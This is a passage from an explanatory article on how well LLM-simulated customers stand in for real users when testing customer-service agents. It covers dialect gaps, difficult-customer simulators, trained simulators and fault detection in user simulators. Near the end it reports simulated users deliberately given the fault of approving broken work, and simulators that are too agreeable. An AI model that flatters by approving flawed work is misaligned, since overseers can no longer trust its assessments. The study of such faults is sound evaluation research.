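| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated customers represented AAVE speakers least accurately and, among younger participants, represented Indians equally badly. The agent also served AAVE speakers less well, more often taking the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item. The difference in success remained after the researchers allowed for education, experience with AI and other factors. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% compared with 52.1%), though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The study can't separate the effect of dialect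 from those of other differences between the two American groups.

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors for the smaller groups are also uncertain. With about 27 conversations at each of six difficulty levels, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly five points by chance, so the 1.3-point gap between India and Nigeria is weak evidence of a real difference.

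Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard. The agent never completed these tasks with the simulator but did so with 30.8% of the American participants. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the "hardest" tasks, since they ran the simulator five times and picked the tasks that failed every time. If the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, it still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row ($0.8^5\approx 0.33$), and the task would look easier on average in new conversations. This doesn't explain the gap between the American groups, because the researchers compared both with the same simulator results.

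### The customers that a default simulator leaves out

It is fairly common for real customers to write in fragments, mix up two orders or not know what to ask for, but a default simulator produces few customers like this. Most are polite, organised and ready with their details. Different personas can collapse into a few types in personality questionnaires, and here their behaviour collapses in the same way.

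As a result, the simulation can miss failures that begin with a customer's mistake. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure. With simulated customers, the agent was solely to blame in 49% of cases and the customer in 40%. With people, the agent was to blame in 24% and the customer in 62%. A company that saw only the simulated failures would work on its agent's accuracy, even though many real customers needed an agent that noticed their misunderstandings.

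The habit of revealing everything early also defeats tests like Doreen's, which depend on what the customer leaves out.

In a sample of 50 tasks, only 1.3% of the participants' messages contained emotional language, so even a perfect imitation of these people would rarely get angry at the agent. A tester who wants to see how an agent handles angry customers has to create them deliberately.

### Writing uncooperative customers

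*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) added four kinds of difficult customer to tau-bench: one who asks for services the agent can't provide, one who chats about unrelated things, one who loses patience, and one who sends very short or unfinished messages. The table gives the success rates of two agents.

| Customer | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
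| Cooperative | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| Wants unavailable services | 41.7% | 36.8% |
| Chats about other things | 39.5% | 32.3% |
| Impatient | 45.1% | 37.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 45.4% | 39.3% |

The chatty customer, who might ask for travel tips during a train booking and complain if the agent ignored the question, caused more failures than the impatient one. Agents often lost track of the booking. GPT-4.1 mini coped well with impatience alone, but its success rate fell to 33.8% when the customer was both impatient and chatty, a drop that testing one trait at a time would have missed.

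Shim and colleagues simulate difficult customers by using separate prompts to generate small talk or angry remarks and a program to cut messages off halfway. The chance of an outburst grows each time the agent fails or takes too long. On MultiWOZ, a set of booking tasks, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 87.6% of the time when a single prompt described a customer who was chatty and sent incomplete messages, but 76.1% of the time with the more elaborate simulator. The two simulators gave nearly the same result for cooperative customers. Human judges preferred the elaborate version's conversations about 70% of the time.

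However, Shim and colleagues made every customer reveal all the information the agent needs. Their program keeps a list of these facts, prevents the customer from leaving until they have all come up, and reruns the conversation if any are missing. This is fair to the agent, which couldn't book a train without knowing the destination. But if Doreen's warfarin were on the list, the program would make her mention it, which would ruin the test. Someone adapting the method would have to separate what a customer must say from what the agent ought to find out.

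Difficult customers are useful for training too. A small model trained only on cooperative conversations succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of those who wanted unavailable services. When the training data included all four difficult types, the success rate rose to 85.7% for customers who wanted unavailable services and rose slightly for cooperative ones.

*AgentWorld* (2026) describes a more adjustable approach. The tester sets the average and spread of each personality trait, and the program samples hundreds of customers from those distributions. Setting average agreeableness to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a mostly disagreeable crowd. Rare combinations of traits can still be missing, because if three independent traits are each extreme in one customer in ten, all three are extreme in only one in 1,000.

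### Asking a model to sound more human

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5 mini's simulated customers on 50 tasks with a prompt that told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

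Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Limiting GPT-4o's politeness made it a better stand-in for AAVE speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but a slightly worse one for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the customer a local name and city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, made almost no difference for Nigeria, and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since there were only 18 tasks and five runs.

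Sounding human and acting in character can even conflict. Salesforce's SalesSim simulates a shop where a model plays a customer with preferences and "dealbreakers", such as a laptop that is too heavy. In the first report on it, *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think* (Pruksachatkun, Wu and Xiong, 2025), a Mistral model made a serious error, such as not stating its preferences or buying something its persona wouldn't want, in 65% of conversations.

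*CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) expanded the idea to 360 personas and five kinds of product, from clothing to games. A decision counts as correct if the customer buys a recommended product that suits the persona, or leaves when the salesperson has offered nothing suitable. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 73.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 72.3%. When they were wrong, it was usually because they were too easily persuaded, so even these newer models can make a fussy customer too agreeable.

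When the researchers prompted the small model Gemma 3 to write more like human shoppers, it revealed fewer requirements in its first message and wrote fewer complete sentences, but the share of its decisions that were correct fell from 41.7% to 24.9%. Someone checking only the style would have preferred these prompts despite the drop in accuracy. Another model's decisions also became less accurate, and a third model's hardly changed.

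### Training models to act as customers

Training has worked better than prompting in some cases. Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on conversations about women's clothing, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded decisions consistent with the persona. On four kinds of product it hadn't trained on, the share of correct decisions rose from about 34% to 65%. Most of the gain came from the examples. The trained model still wrote in complete sentences and revealed too many requirements in its first message.

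*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 8,040 real conversations between businesses and users of a mobile app for training. A conversation succeeds if the user leaves contact details, which 51% of real users in the test set did. General models were far off in both directions. Only 5.8% of the customers played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 left their details, compared with 79.7% of those played by Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, so not every model makes customers too cooperative.

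TRACER's training has two stages. The model first learns to write like the users in the data and to estimate how interested they are at each point. It then holds whole conversations with a fixed assistant and earns a reward if its interest rises and falls as the real user's did and ends at the same level. Only about 12% of its simulated customers left their details after the first stage, compared with 50.5% after the second. After both stages, the model correctly predicted the outcome of 79% of individual conversations, compared with at most 58% for models not trained on this data. Human judges could not tell its conversations from real ones.

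The match to the population is impressive, and it extended to a set of financial customer-service conversations that TRACER had never seen. But it doesn't ensure that rare users are covered. If one user in 1,000 is unusual in some important way, 8,040 conversations contain about eight such people, too few to have much influence on the training. A tester would still need to write a persona for that kind of user and check that the model could play it.

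Training also doesn't guarantee a good simulator outside its original setting. The four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested on tau-bench scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. Agents did worse with these models than with people, apparently because the models struggled to play the customer. For example, UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

### People who were playing a part

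The people in both tau-bench studies were also playing assigned roles. They didn't own a broken air purifier, had no money at stake, and were paid to finish. Real customers are probably less patient and more likely to give up, which would make the gap between simulated and real customers larger than these studies suggest. But some of the confusion may have come from the role, since a participant who has just read about an order can forget details that the real customer would know.

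People can follow their own preferences more freely when they shop for themselves. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people complete two shopping tasks with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, then built a simulated twin of each person. The twins usually agreed with their human counterparts on whether to buy something, but chose the same product only about 2% of the time. They also rated their satisfaction more cautiously than people did, whereas the simulators on tau-bench gave generous ratings.

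The later *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 351 sessions in which people worked with an agent on their own projects, such as apps, games and designs, instead of role-playing. The sessions covered 23 languages. Six simulators then replayed each session from the same opening request. The study combined three scores: whether the simulated users ranked nine agents as real users did, whether they behaved like real users on average, and whether each one kept the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

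Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest overall, with 70 out of 100, but an older simulator based on GPT-5 mini scored 69 and was the best at ranking agents. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to act as a user, came last with 51. The newer models still tended to help the agent. A person who wanted an on-screen overlay for a video game just complained that it wasn't updating, while GPT-5.6 Terra, in the same role, found a programming error and told the agent how to fix it.

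Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested how well different sets of measures detect faults in simulated users. They planted ten faults, such as a changed goal or a tendency to approve broken work. Three existing sets each detected only five or six. The team's new set detected all ten, though the team had also designed the faults.

The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did little better than chance in a related test. A group of normal simulated users scored higher than a faulty group only 55% of the time, even when every user in the faulty group had been told to approve broken work. The new measure of users' actions separated those two groups perfectly, but none of the new measures of average behaviour could detect the fault when half of the users or fewer had it.

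One fault, ending conversations too early, made the simulation look better. The normal simulated users talked for longer than real people, so the shorter conversations brought the average length closer to the human average, even though the users now left before checking the agent's work.
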